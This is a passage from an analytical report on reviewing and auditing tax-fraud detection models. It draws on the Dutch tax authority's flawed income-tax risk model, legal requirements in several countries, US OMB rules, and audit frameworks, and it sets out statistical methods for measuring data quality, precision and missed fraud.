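*IH Risk Model* (2015) is a manual by the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, for an income-tax model it developed in a programme run by the consulting firm Accenture. The authority received about 12 million returns a year, and its selection software picked about 1.1 million for examination, some at random and the rest by hand-written rules. The software had 412 rules for people without business income. The rules aimed at risk led to extra tax in 30 percent of the returns they selected, and the model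 was supposed to do better.

The developers wanted to predict which taxpayers owed more than they had declared. For the first version, they used a field in the examination results that marked a "positive" correction. The field also included fines and interest, typically for lateness, and these were common enough to obscure the real corrections. In effect, the model predicted which returns would be late, even though they had already arrived. A reviewer who knew how the authority recorded fines would probably have objected to the field, but one who read only its name would have approved it.

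The corrected version compared the tax due after examination with the tax calculated from the return, which measures error rather than fraud. It also treated a taxpayer who had paid too much as a miss, the same as one whose return was right. The developers listed overpayment as a possible later target, but according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Tax and Customs Administration books good results using risk models* (2019), the authority's models still selected only returns suspected of declaring too little. Whether to look for people who overpay is a policy choice that shouldn't depend on how a programmer defines a variable.

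The training data changed too. The first version was trained on randomly selected returns, and the second on 2011 returns that officials had examined by hand, most of which the old rules had picked. A later slide describes the model as "overly optimistic" about how many errors it would find among ordinary taxpayers, and the developers scaled its predictions down. Scaling corrects the level of the scores but does not change their ranking, so it could not solve the selective labels problem.

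Ten smaller models scored parts of the return, such as housing or healthcare costs, to show the examiner where to look. Examiners were meant to check only the parts that a rule flagged, but they also looked at others, and the developers had no record of which. One definition gives a part that nobody checked the same value as a part that an examiner found correct, although the same page requires the developers to leave out unchecked parts. The only way to find out which version the model learned from is to check the code.

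Some of the data could also stand in for protected traits. All the smaller models used the taxpayer's personal details, for the fair reason that marital status and children matter to most tax questions. A list of ideas from May 2014 is more troubling because it includes a new personal tax number, with the comment "more chance of mistake". That may well be true, but a new number often belongs to a recent immigrant, as the authority recognised in the documentation for its childcare-benefit model. A list of complexity measures from January 2015 does not include this idea. A reviewer would therefore know what to ask the developers but would still need their answer.

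The hand-written rules need the same scrutiny. The Belastingdienst papers describe "political rules", which selected whole groups because of a political decision and which the developers said did not represent risk. One such rule selected everyone who claimed the allowance for young disabled people. It may have had a good reason, such as checking entitlement to the allowance. But the developers left these rules running beside the model, so a review of the model alone would have missed the system's most direct selection by disability.

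People also had to decide how large an error had to be to count. Without a minimum, the model might have filled the queue with trivial corrections. At a meeting in December 2014, they settled on two thresholds, one tied to the authority's policy on which corrections to make and one to the median correction. To test the model, the developers planned to examine 1,400 returns from the 5 percent with the highest scores and 400 from the other 95 percent. The 400 are more valuable for reviewing the method, because only they can show what the model misses. A presentation from January 2015 describes a check of the top 4 percent instead, about 1,000 returns, so a reviewer would need to ask whether anyone examined the 400 and what the results were.

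### What the papers could not show

When the Dutch government gave parliament these papers in 2024, it warned in *Actuele onderwerpen, moties en toezeggingen*, an annex to its letter, that they came from different stages of development and contained suggestions that nobody carried out. The authority had also changed its models over the years, and it stopped using this one in 2019. The government added that words such as "Foreign" and "Disabled" refer to entries on the tax form, for example the tax credit for young disabled people. On this account, "Foreign" was not a field for ethnicity. Such entries could still act as proxies, since most people who claim a disability credit are disabled.

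The public version has the success rates and thresholds blacked out. An outsider can see that staff had agreed on a minimum success rate for the pilot, but not what it was or whether the model reached it. Several spaces for recording who approved a stage and when are empty or carry a note that no date is available.

Even complete documentation would not show how the model worked in practice, and a reviewer would have learned more about the income-tax model by spending an afternoon watching an examiner use it. The smaller models were meant to direct examiners to the right part of the return, but the Netherlands Court of Audit found in 2019 that the income-tax model could not indicate specifically where the errors were, so examiners still had to go through the returns by hand. A relatively simple model for VAT refunds did much better, raising the share of selected returns with errors from 17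 to 34 percent and bringing in about €60 million a year.

The most worrying page is a February 2015 memo from a unit called EHI, which had to help decide which returns officials should examine first from a 2013 backlog of about 1.5 million. Its staff wrote that they knew the model only from presentations and conversations. They had no documentation of its specifications or test results (the manual is dated four months later), and could not give a well-founded opinion on using it. They still proposed using it as much as possible, because good cooperation with the developers gave them the impression that this was responsible.

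The memo also shows how a choice of method can limit later review of cases. For two categories of returns, EHI proposed to use only those where the model and an old rule pointed to the same part of the return. The examiner's screen showed only the rule, so an examiner would not have known why the model had ranked the return highly.

### A legal minimum in Germany, a signature in Finland

German law regulates some of these choices. Section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code allows tax authorities to use automated risk management systems to judge whether a case needs further investigation, and sets four minimum requirements. The system must select enough cases at random for officials to examine in full. Officials must examine whatever the system flags. They must also be able to choose cases for full examination themselves, and the authorities must regularly review whether the system meets its aims.

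Random selection is the only one of these that reliably reaches people the system would never flag. Letting officials pick cases helps when they know something the designers left out, though the experiments in Senegal suggest that this depends heavily on which officials do the picking. Reviewers of the method therefore need a record of how each return was selected, so that they can separate the results of the model, the rules, the officials and random selection.

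The law doesn't define "enough", but the sample size determines how precisely the authority can estimate the fraud it misses. The invented authority would find about 21 frauds in 10,000 random examinations, and could estimate from them that it was missing somewhere between 1,200 and 3,000. If it examined only 1,000 unflagged returns, it would find about two, and the true figure could be anywhere from around 200 to nearly 7,000. The smaller sample might satisfy the wording of the law, but the authority would learn almost nothing from it about how much fraud it was missing.

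Section 88(5) also doesn't set how often the review must take place, require an independent reviewer, or give the reviewer power to suspend the system. It forbids publishing details that could endanger uniform and lawful taxation, so outsiders can't easily check the quality of the reviews. Despite these gaps, the statute makes random examinations a condition of using the system, which protects the examinations when a manager wants the staff for more profitable work.

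Finland's law on information management in public administration, as amended in 2023, requires an authority to make a documented decision before it starts deciding matters automatically. Someone therefore has to take responsibility for the system at a definite time. The half-empty approval fields in the Dutch papers did not establish that anyone had done so. But the Finnish duty concerns automated decisions, so a tax authority could argue that it does not apply to a tool that only sends returns to an official. The same argument makes Article 22 of the GDPR difficult to apply.

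### Belgium's approvals and their limits

The Belgian tax administration has made part of method review routine. *Balancing fraud analytics with legal requirements* (Simonofski, Tombal et al., 2022) is based on interviews with 21 managers, lawyers and IT staff between August and December 2020. Eight worked on tax fraud at the federal finance ministry and 13 on social security, so much of the study concerns benefits and contributions. The researchers also read strategy documents and internal notes, and checked their main findings with the interviewees. Because the pandemic prevented them from observing staff at work, the study is better evidence of what procedures exist than of how well people follow them.

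A data miner at the finance ministry who wants to look for fraud must fill in a form stating the project's purpose and the data it needs. The president of the ministry's executive committee must approve it. Every three months, the head of the data miners checks whether the team is using the data as agreed and whether the project is still relevant and making progress. If not, the team loses access and must delete the data.

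Using data from outside the ministry usually requires a decision by a separate Information Security Committee. Simonofski and colleagues report that some of its members also held posts in the administrations whose requests they ruled on, and that the European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Belgium. Some requests failed. In an example from benefits, an agency asked for applicants' IP addresses to check whether they were really in Belgium, but the request was refused as disproportionate.

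Tax inspectors also test the signals by investigating some of the cases on a list. They tell the data miners whether the signal was useful, and take more cases from the list only if it was. This is a sensible check that takes little effort and can stop a bad signal before it affects thousands of people. But the inspectors' feedback never includes the frauds the system missed. The formal approvals cover purposes and data, and the study describes no equivalent approval of a threshold or of an acceptable rate of false flags.

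Customs is the hard case because a model there learns from inspectors' feedback, updates itself every day and produces hundreds of new selection rules that no person has written. The researchers worry that a shrinking staff with quotas to meet will eventually just apply them.

One of the six trade-offs in the study is that authorisation protects people's data but takes time, and customs fraud moves quickly. Collecting as little data as possible can leave investigators without the data they need at the right time. Citizens have a right to know about the processing, yet the information is scattered over many websites or not public at all. As fraud becomes more complicated, the simple methods that data miners can explain may stop working, and the ministry may have to buy software it doesn't understand. Explaining a method also helps fraudsters avoid detection.

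The share of cases that a review of the data-mining method covers varies by tax. According to the interviewees, data mining starts about 20 percent of direct income tax cases and about 80 percent of VAT cases. A review of only the software would therefore miss how most income tax cases are selected.

### Who takes part, how often, and who can say no

The Dutch mistakes suggest who should take part in a review. It needed a tax specialist who knew what the field contained to catch the error about fines, and a statistician to see that a model trained on rule-selected returns would be too optimistic. A lawyer should have asked about the tax number and the disability rule. A review also needs examiners. When the pilot began, many of them rejected the way the developers had grouped the parts of the return, and the developers rebuilt the smaller models after a workshop with them.

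At least one reviewer should have no stake in the model. Developers know it best, but people who have spent a year on a model want to see it used. The Belastingdienst team does deserve credit for writing down its own error. Outside advice works better if the authority has to answer it in public. In November 2025, for example, the Dutch state secretary responsible for the tax authority sent parliament the report of an advisory committee on analytics, together with management's response. Both are listed in *Stand-van-zakenbrief Belastingdienst* (2025).

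A new target, data source, rule or threshold should trigger a fresh review, as should a change in tax law or the tax form. The Dutch team used a model built on 2011 returns to score 2013 returns, after the numbering of some sections had changed. A system can also lose accuracy without anyone touching it, as taxpayers, law or data change. Because of this drift, approval should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year. Daily approval isn't realistic for a model like the Belgian customs one, but reviewers could approve limits on what an update may change, keep a fixed version for comparison, and have the authority go back to it if the new rules start producing many more false flags. The tests belong to a technical audit.

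A reviewer can stop deployment only if it can't start without the reviewer's approval. The builders then have to produce the evidence, and no response counts as a refusal. The pass mark should be set before the results are known. In January 2015 the Dutch developers asked their programme board to let 30 examiners start on 10,000 returns that March, while a second pilot was still testing the examiners' instructions and validating the value models. A reviewer with a veto should have made the start depend on the pilot's results, or at least capped the rollout until they arrived. There was still a case for starting early, since the returns were meant to be simple and real use teaches things a pilot can't. The authority also needs a way to carry on without the model, such as the old rules, or nobody will dare to use the veto in the middle of a filing season.

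### Do officials know enough to do this?

The obvious objection is that tax officials can't judge a statistical model, so their approval would be a formality. EHI's memo is good evidence for this, because EHI's staff approved a model they admitted they could not assess.

They lacked documentation, though, and it is hard to say how they would have done with it. Much of what went wrong in the Dutch project can be understood without advanced mathematics. A tax official can ask whether a field includes late fines, whether anyone checked a particular part of the return, and why the list selects everyone with a disability allowance. The examiners who objected to the groupings did so because they knew tax returns.

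Authorities can also choose methods their staff understand. Belgian data miners told Simonofski and colleagues that they avoided black boxes when selecting cases and described their own methods as "simple but effective". The researchers advise some caution about these statements because the public cannot check them. Investigators working on individual cases, however, used commercial software that they could not fully explain. They expected the supplier to help if asked because it would want to keep them as customers, but that expectation is a weak basis for defending a tax bill.

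Reviewing the method still requires statisticians. A tax specialist is unlikely to notice that scaling a model's scores leaves its ranking unchanged, or to know how many random examinations are enough. An authority without statisticians can borrow them from a university, a statistics office or another ministry. Their work takes little time compared with reviewing cases. Five people working on the invented authority's method for a month would spend about 750 hours, while reviewing each of its flags for an hour would take 57,500. An authority should use a simpler model if it can't find anyone outside the development team who understands the current one well enough to challenge it.

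## Against which standards can a detection system be checked?

A reviewer who understands a model still needs a criterion to compare it with, which in a technical audit is what a law, policy or standard requires. The condition is what the auditor finds in practice, and a finding describes the gap between the criterion and the condition. Under GAO's Government Auditing Standards, which govern much public auditing in the United States, a finding also covers the cause and effect of the gap.

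In September 2026 TIGTA reported on five AI uses that help the IRS select its work. It checked them against a federal requirement to document the data's quality and suitability for the model's purpose. According to ExecutiveGov, IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked their data and judged them fit, but only one of the five uses had testing records. TIGTA could establish that records were missing, but it had no equally firm basis for calling the data unfit, because the requirement does not define fitness. It concluded that the lack of written procedures "may result in inaccurate, biased, or unreliable AI outputs", as quoted in FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*.

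Vague criteria usually lead to vague findings, but precise criteria tend to cover whatever is easy to count. GAO found that the IRS did not state how AI was supposed to benefit the agency for more than a quarter of its AI uses. Anyone can repeat that count, but it doesn't show whether the benefits the IRS did state ever appeared.

### From statutes to house rules

Statutes have the most force, because an authority can't waive them and courts can enforce them. German law, for example, sets four requirements for risk management systems. The EU's AI Act is also binding law, but its high-risk duties largely exclude administrative tax systems. Binding policies that a central government office imposes on agencies rank second, and they usually include a procedure for exceptions. Audit offices' frameworks rank third. An authority doesn't have to adopt one, but the audit office can use it anyway and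 report the result to parliament. Voluntary technical standards rank fourth, because they bind only organisations that choose them or accept them in a contract. An authority's own rules rank last because management can rewrite them, although staff must follow them until then.

The standards with the most legal force are often not the most useful for checking a system. A tax authority's internal rules can specify the data field, the test and the number that a statute leaves out. A standard with little force also gains some when a body with more authority adopts it. The framework in the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021), for instance, draws on COBIT, a professional association's standard for managing IT, and on the international security standard ISO/IEC 27002. An auditor can similarly take the duty from the strongest source available and the details of the test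 from a weaker one.

### China's rule for monitoring equipment

Article 41 of China's Administrative Punishment Law sets unusually concrete rules for electronic equipment that authorities use to record breaches of the law. Under the National People's Congress' English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), an authority must carry out a legal and a technical review of the equipment. The review must ensure that the equipment meets the relevant standards, is reasonably placed and is clearly marked, and the authority must publish its location. Officials must then check what the equipment recorded, and they cannot use a record as evidence for a penalty if it is unchecked or fails the check. The revised law took effect on 15 July 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Administrative Punishments Law of the People's Republic of China*.

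Article 41 requires a review of the method and a review of each case. An authority that skips the case review cannot use the recording as evidence. An auditor could easily test compliance by drawing 200 penalties based on recordings and checking each file for a dated note of the official's review. The files should exist, because Article 47 requires authorities to record the whole penalty process and keep the records.

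The rule suits devices such as traffic cameras, and China Daily described it as covering such devices when the law passed. Xixin Wang, who wrote the Chinese contribution to the collection on Mrs Lupin's case, also gives traffic recording as the typical use. Wang extends the rule to tax fraud by analogy. If a tax authority gathers evidence of fraud with a data-mining system, an official must verify that evidence before the authority imposes a penalty. The authority must also explain to the taxpayer what the evidence is and how it led to the decision.

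The analogy works better for data matching than for risk scores. An official can look at a photograph to see whether the car passed a red light, and can likewise check whether the building firm's payment record is accurate. A risk score of 87 is an inference with no picture to compare it with, so it is hard to say what an "accurate" one would be. Article 41 also covers only evidence for penalties. Like the duty to give reasons, it would probably not help Mrs Lupin if the authority used the score only to select her. However, Wang expects a court to annul a tax bill that the authority can't explain, on the broader principle that a burdensome decision can't rest on technology alone.

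### The American rules for high-impact AI

On 3 April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-25-21, which lists seven minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do | Where the wording is loose |
|---|---|---|
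| Testing before deployment | Run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes and plan how to reduce risks | No result counts as a fail |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, data, effects on people, costs and dates for reassessment | "Fitness" of the data |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for worse performance, unlawful effects and changes in use | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess operators on the specific system | "Sufficient" |
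| Human oversight | Provide oversight and a fail-safe against significant harm | "Suitable"; "when practicable" |
| Remedies | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal | "When appropriate" |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, and use the comments | "Where appropriate" |

The impact assessment gives an auditor the most evidence to check. Someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system must review the assessment, and the reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk and has to sign. An auditor can check the reviewer's job history, compare the dates of the comments and the signature, and see whether anyone answered the objections. Practices that carry a qualifier are harder to audit. To fault an agency for not monitoring a model "where feasible", the auditor first has to show that monitoring was feasible.

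If a high-impact use does not follow the practices, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. However, the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. A tax authority could easily make the second argument about a refund-fraud model during filing season. OMB limits this risk by requiring the officer to recertify each waiver every year and the agency to publish a summary of it. At the IRS, only the Treasury's chief AI officer can grant a waiver, so the decision does not rest with the managers who want the model to run.

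Pilots can also go ahead without following all the practices if they are small and short and a senior official has certified them. Where possible, the people affected should be able to opt out. The IRS's AI agent that would build fraud cases is at the pilot stage, so an auditor should ask for the certification and the pilot's end date.

Some agencies were not ready in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs moved four deployed high-impact uses back to an earlier stage or retired them, which took them outside the requirements. That is legitimate if the software is actually switched off. To check this, an auditor needs access logs and a list of any old scores that staff still use. The Dutch tax authority, for example, kept using old childcare-benefit scores.

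### Which tax systems the American rules cover

The seven practices apply only to "high-impact" AI, a loosely defined term. AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, a person's rights or access to government services. OMB adds that human oversight alone does not take a system out of this category. But agencies can read the definition narrowly. For example, FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office considers AI that helps evaluate job applicants unlikely to be high-impact.

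OMB's list of uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact does not mention tax examinations. The IRS's own governance policy of February 2026 fills this gap by presuming that AI is high-impact if it "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer faces an examination or which parts of the return the examiner looks at. This wording covers far more than "principal basis" does. A score that an examiner glances at before choosing a file surely influences the choice, even if the examiner also has other reasons.

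The responsible official can still rebut the presumption that a model is high-impact, and the outcome depends on OMB's narrower definition. The official must justify the rebuttal in writing, the IRS's review team gives a second opinion, and an internal board decides. A technical audit should therefore begin with the models that officials have declared not to be high-impact. A written justification is weak if its only reason is that a person makes the final decision.

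OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that consists only of rules written by people, but a system can't be excluded just for being simple. Under this definition, the IRS's DIF score should count as AI because the IRS derives the formula from past examinations, though management disagrees. The identity-theft filters would probably be exempt if people wrote all their rules. Those filters selected millions of legitimate returns in 2024, so the exemption could cover more false flags than any of the IRS's learned models produces. If the filters are exempt, an auditor can still check them against the seven practices as a voluntary standard, but can't report a breach.

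### Frameworks for auditors and voluntary standards

An audit office's framework can cover such filters, because the office decides what to examine. The Netherlands Court of Audit defines an algorithm as any set of instructions that a computer follows automatically, which includes hand-written rules. Its framework looks at an algorithm from five perspectives:

- governance and accountability, such as who owns the algorithm and what it is for;
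- the model and its data;
- privacy;
- IT general controls, such as access rights, back-ups and a log of changes;
- ethics, which runs through the other four.

The framework links about 60 questions to specific risks. General questions about the algorithm's use come first and determine which of the others matter. The auditor then scores the answers. Several questions would have exposed faults in the Dutch income-tax model, including whether anyone has documented the design, which the EHI staff who approved the model had not seen, and whether the authority updates the model when the law changes. There is also a question about target leakage, which occurs when the data given to a model already contain the outcome it should predict. For example, a tax model that used a code examiners enter only after finding an error would perform very well in tests but be useless on new returns.

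The Court of Audit tried the framework on three government algorithms, one of which recommended extra checks on citizens' applications. Two of the three owners could not prove that they were controlling the IT risks, partly because outside suppliers managed the software and officials had assumed that the controls existed. The trial also showed that good criteria can conflict. One agency had designed its system to flag a problem with an application without giving the reason, so that assessors would make their own checks. Withholding the reason makes the system less explainable, but it may well improve human oversight. The auditor has to judge which matters more for the system's purpose, and a total score would hide that judgement.

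Most of the questions are also yes-or-no questions. An authority can truthfully answer that it has a documented policy on performance targets even if those targets are very low. The Netherlands Court of Audit saw this problem and urged the government to turn the framework into practical quality requirements.

GAO's AI accountability framework, also from 2021, has four parts: governance, data, performance and monitoring. It adds procedures that an auditor can follow, such as interviewing developers and testing documents. GAO separates the data used to build a model from the data the model uses in operation. This distinction is helpful for tax because selective labels distort past examinations, while late payers' records affect this year's returns. GAO also expects each agency to decide how much drift it will accept before someone intervenes.

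The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework has four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (identify a system's context and possible harms), measure those harms, and manage them. TIGTA cited it in the September report. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, an organisation should devote most resources to the highest-risk systems, such as those trained on Social Security numbers and those whose outputs affect people. The framework is voluntary. It is more useful for planning an audit than for judging whether a system passes, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate.

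ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), from two international standards bodies, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including risk assessments, internal audits and regular reviews by senior managers. An outside body can certify that an organisation meets them. The certificate covers the management system and not any particular model, so an authority could hold one while 86 percent of its flags were false. ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on carrying out and documenting an impact assessment, which an auditor could use to judge whether an assessment under M-25-21 has left something out. Taxpayers have to buy either standard to read it.

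The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have worked on standards for the AI Act's high-risk duties at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has published a standard's reference in its Official Journal, a high-risk system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. A purely administrative tax model does not need that presumption, but the tax authority could still use the standards' tests or write them into a contract with a supplier such as Quantexa.

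### Turning one requirement into tests

M-25-21 requires an agency to describe the data's "fitness for the AI's intended purpose". Nobody can test that fitness until the agency states the purpose narrowly. Suppose the invented authority writes that its model ranks this year's returns from self-employed people by the chance that each understates the tax due by more than $500. The next step is to list the ways the data could be unfit for that purpose and set a test, a kind of evidence and a pass mark for each.

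| Possible fault | Test | Evidence | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payers' records arrive late | Count the expected records present on the day of scoring | Arrival logs for three filing seasons | 98 percent present, and no flag based only on a missing record |
| A record is under the wrong taxpayer | Compare 1,000 random records with the payers' originals | The checker's worksheet | At most 4 wrong |
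| The model's copy differs from the source | Compare 1,000 random returns in both systems | Both extracts, with dates | At most 4 different |
| The outcome field measures something else | A tax specialist judges 200 closed examinations without seeing the field | The specialist's notes | Agreement in at least 190, with no pattern in the rest |
| Past examinations leave people out | Count the random examinations of self-employed people | A record of how officials selected each return | At least 1,000 from the past three years |
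| The law or the form has changed | Compare every field with the current form | A field list signed by a tax specialist | No unexplained change |

The first version of the Dutch income-tax model would have failed the outcome-field test because that field included fines for lateness. The comparison with the source system responds to a warning from the IRS about the data warehouse that supplied all five uses in TIGTA's report. On an internal web page, the IRS advises users not to rely on the warehouse's data in place of the source systems for operational decisions.

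These pass marks are illustrations, but an authority can derive its own. One error to check for is a record under the wrong taxpayer's number, the mistake the building firm made with the electrician's $15,000. Suppose the authority would accept a dataset with 0.2 percent of its records wrong in this way, but not one with 1 percent wrong. A small sample doesn't separate the two well. If an auditor checks 300 records and allows no errors, the bad dataset has only a 5 percent chance of passing, but the good one has about a 45 percent chance of failing. If the auditor checks 1,000 records and allows up to four errors, the bad dataset passes about 3 percent of the time and the good one about 95 percent. Checking 1,000 records takes about 83 hours at five minutes each.

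The tolerated error rate should depend on the harm that errors cause. If the authority receives 2 million payment records, an error rate of 1 percent puts 20,000 payments on the wrong people's files. Each could make an honest return look as though it omitted income. A limit of 0.1 percent would allow at most 2,000, but the auditor would need to check 10,000 records to enforce it as reliably, which takes about 830 hours. An authority that can't spare the time could check only the records that would trigger a flag, since these cause most of the harm.

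The tax authority should decide in advance what to do if the system fails a test. Each test needs its own consequence, such as retraining the model or leaving out a data source, because a good result on one test can't make up for a failure on another. For example, a model may do well on late records even though its outcome field measures lateness rather than fraud. Someone with the power to stop the model should approve the list of tests and consequences.

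### The missing number

A model can flag too many honest people even if its data passes all six tests. M-25-21, the Dutch and GAO frameworks, NIST's framework and the ISO standards don't specify how many such flags are too many, what share of frauds a system must catch, or how many minutes an official must spend on a flag. Even for privacy, where the law is older, the measures are incomplete. MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says* reports that in March 2026 GAO recommended that OMB issue guidance on performance metrics for privacy and on auditing models that contain sensitive data.

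The IRS policy requires officials to plan the withdrawal of a high-impact model that is "not performing at an appropriate level". Without a number for that level, a manager can always argue that a disappointing model meets it, which weakens this requirement.

A single figure in a general standard would be too strict for one tax and too lax for another. Suppose a rule required at least half of all flags to be correct. At the invented authority, where 1 percent of returns are fraudulent and the system catches 80 percent of them, the rule would allow up to 8,000 false flags, or 0.8 percent of honest taxpayers. If 10 percent of returns were fraudulent, it would allow 80,000, or 8.9 percent of honest taxpayers. A limit on the share of honest taxpayers flagged would avoid this problem, but it would not account for how serious the fraud is or whether a flag leads to a quick look at the file or a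 frozen refund.

So the authority, or preferably the legislature, has to set the figure for each system. The invented authority's two thresholds illustrate one way to do this. The looser threshold catches 2,000 more frauds than the stricter one but wrongly flags 39,600 more honest people, or about 20 for each extra fraud. If a false flag takes five hours of the taxpayer's time, valued at $30 an hour, and one hour of an official's, valued at $60, those 20 flags cost about $4,200. The looser threshold is worth using only if the average extra fraud it stops is larger than that. This calculation leaves out worry, delayed refunds and the deterrence of other fraudsters, and people will disagree about how to value them.

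An official could write a limit of 20 false flags for each additional fraud detected into the impact assessment and sign it. An auditor could then test the system's flagging threshold against that limit, using random examinations to estimate how many frauds fall on each side of the threshold. Because the official signed the assessment, taxpayers who think 20 is too many would know whose decision to challenge.

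## How is a technical audit carried out, step by step?

Once the criteria are settled, the auditor can start collecting evidence. Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, describe a process similar to a financial audit, in which the auditor agrees the scope, obtains the documents, verifies them and publishes the findings. Verification usually takes the most work, because a document shows only how someone believes the system works. Under the European Data Protection Board's *Checklist for AI Auditing* (2024), the auditor should inspect the system as people actually use it.

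The table applies this to a tax-fraud system. The auditor freezes the model version before measuring performance because the authority may otherwise replace the model during the measurement.

| Step | Evidence to obtain | Record to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and inventory | List of systems, contracts, scheduled computer jobs | Components inside and outside the scope, with reasons |
| Purpose and legal basis | Signed purpose, statute, impact assessment, list of who reads the scores | Each actual use beside the law that permits it |
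| Data lineage and quality | Source files, conversion code, record counts | A map from source to score, with unexplained losses |
| Code and version | Code, trained model, settings, change log | A digital fingerprint of each file |
| Rerun | Inputs stored on the day of scoring | Old and new scores, and the cause of each difference |
| Performance | Random samples of flagged and unflagged returns | Precision and recall, with ranges |
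| Threshold | The decision that set it, all scores, the actual queue | Flags and estimated frauds at several thresholds |
| Stability and drift | Scores and outcomes by month | Changes beside the dates of new laws, forms and versions |
| Security and access | User accounts, staff list, logs | Accounts and changes that nobody could justify |
| Use by staff | Review logs, planted cases, observation | What officials saw and did, with error rates |
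| Findings and follow-up | The owner's reply, proof of repair | Each finding, its deadline and the repeated test |

### Finding every component

Auditors can start with an authority's own list of systems, but it may be incomplete. When GAO checked the IRS's AI inventory, it tested whether required fields were filled in and dates were consistent, then read other documents and interviewed officials to find missing entries. It found that 43 AI uses had begun before August 2022, when the IRS first published an inventory, but did not appear in the internal list until 2023 or later. A tool for spotting possible insider threats took from November 2022 to June 2025 to appear. Almost every Dutch ministry told the Netherlands Court of Audit that it had no complete list of its algorithms.

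An auditor can also draw 200 recent tax examinations at random and trace each back to the rule, model, tip or official that selected it. If any trace leads to something missing from the list of components, such as a spreadsheet, the list is incomplete. Even if all 200 lead to listed components, an unlisted one could still account for up to about 1.5 percent of examinations. The auditor may find it by checking contracts, invoices and the programs that run overnight on the authority's servers.

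The scope should also cover everyone who handles the system. The EDPB checklist separates training a model, operating it and making decisions based on its output, and notes that different organisations may be responsible for each. For example, a consultant might train the tax model, a government computing centre might run it, and local offices might act on the cases it flags. Auditing only the consultant's work would reveal little about what happens to taxpayers.

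The auditor checks the system's purpose and legal basis by comparing its documented uses with a year of access logs. Suppose the debt-collection department has been using fraud scores to decide whom to telephone first. That use needs its own legal basis, and the impact assessment probably doesn't mention it. The Spanish data protection authority's list of audit items, summarised in PANELFIT's *Annex I*, also includes the division of responsibilities and any sensitive information that the software infers about people.

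### Tracing the data and rerunning the model

Data lineage is the path that information takes from its source to the model. For the electrician's missing $15,000, the auditor would start with the building firm's file, find the payment in the authority's intake system, and follow it through each conversion until it becomes part of the score. Tracing fifty returns by hand is enough to expose many faults, especially if half are awkward cases such as amended returns. The tests of fitness in the previous section also belong at this step.

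Counting records at each stage catches losses that tracing 50 returns would miss. If 2 million payment records enter the intake system and 1,988,000 reach the matching program, someone has to account for the other 12,000. The auditor should also check how the software handles missing records. A program that writes a zero when a payer's record is late gives the model the same input for "no payment" and "not known yet".

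The auditor next establishes exactly which system the authority is running. The auditor collects the code, the trained model, the settings and a list of supporting software, and computes a digital fingerprint of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. If the archived model's fingerprint differs from that of the model in use, the authority has supplied the wrong model. The documentation needs to cover design choices as well as settings. A Dutch ministry had recorded the parameters of one algorithm it managed itself, but not the model's design.

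The auditor can then rerun the model on a separate computer. Suppose the auditor uses the stored inputs for 10,000 returns, including many close to the threshold, and gets the original score for 9,960. If the other 40 returns all contain a payment that someone corrected later, the authority has stored the corrected data and lost the original inputs. If those 40 have nothing in common, the authority may have used a different version of the model on some days. Rounding differences don't matter unless they change which returns the system flags.

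A matching score shows that the software produced the recorded result, but not that the result was right. To check the documentation, a programmer who has never seen the code can build a simple version from the written description and compare the scores. A large gap means the description is wrong or incomplete.

Privacy rules can prevent auditors from rerunning an algorithm on its original data. One of the three algorithms in the Netherlands Court of Audit's 2021 trial did not store its input data, to comply with privacy law, so the auditors could not check the data after a run. A supplier had checked the data beforehand, but the auditors could not establish whether the algorithm met their ethical principles. A tax authority could reduce this conflict by keeping the inputs for flagged returns and a random sample of other returns in a locked archive, and deleting them when the periods for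 appeal and audit end. It would need a legal basis for the archive.

### Measuring performance and missed fraud

Precision is fairly easy to measure. The auditor draws 1,000 of the 57,500 flagged returns at random and has examiners check them without knowing which returns the system flagged. If 139 are fraudulent, precision is about 14 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 12 to 16 percent.

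Recall is harder because it depends on the frauds among the 942,500 unflagged returns. Suppose examiners check 5,000 of these, also drawn at random, and find 11 frauds:

missed frauds ≈ 942,500 × 11 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 2,070

Another sample might easily contain 7 frauds or 16. The 95 percent range for the total number of missed frauds is roughly 1,040 to 3,710. Recall, or 8,000 ÷ (8,000 + missed frauds), is therefore between about 68 and 89 percent. Uncertainty about the 8,000 widens that range slightly.

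A more precise estimate takes much more staff time. If 20,000 examinations found 44 frauds, the range for missed fraud would narrow to about 1,510 to 2,780, and the range for recall to 74 to 84 percent. At 10 hours per full examination, the smaller sample of 5,000 takes 50,000 hours and the larger one 200,000. By comparison, reviewing every flag for an hour takes 57,500 hours. An authority could spread the smaller sample over several years, but the result would then be an average across several versions of the system.

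Past examinations are not a reliable substitute for this work. Suppose officials opened 2,000 unflagged returns because of tips and found 100 frauds. Applying that 5 percent rate to all unflagged returns gives an estimate of 47,125 missed frauds, which is far too high because the tips led officials to suspicious returns. Treating every unexamined return as honest gives a total of 100, which is too low. Both errors are forms of the selective labels problem, and adding more tip-based cases would not correct either.

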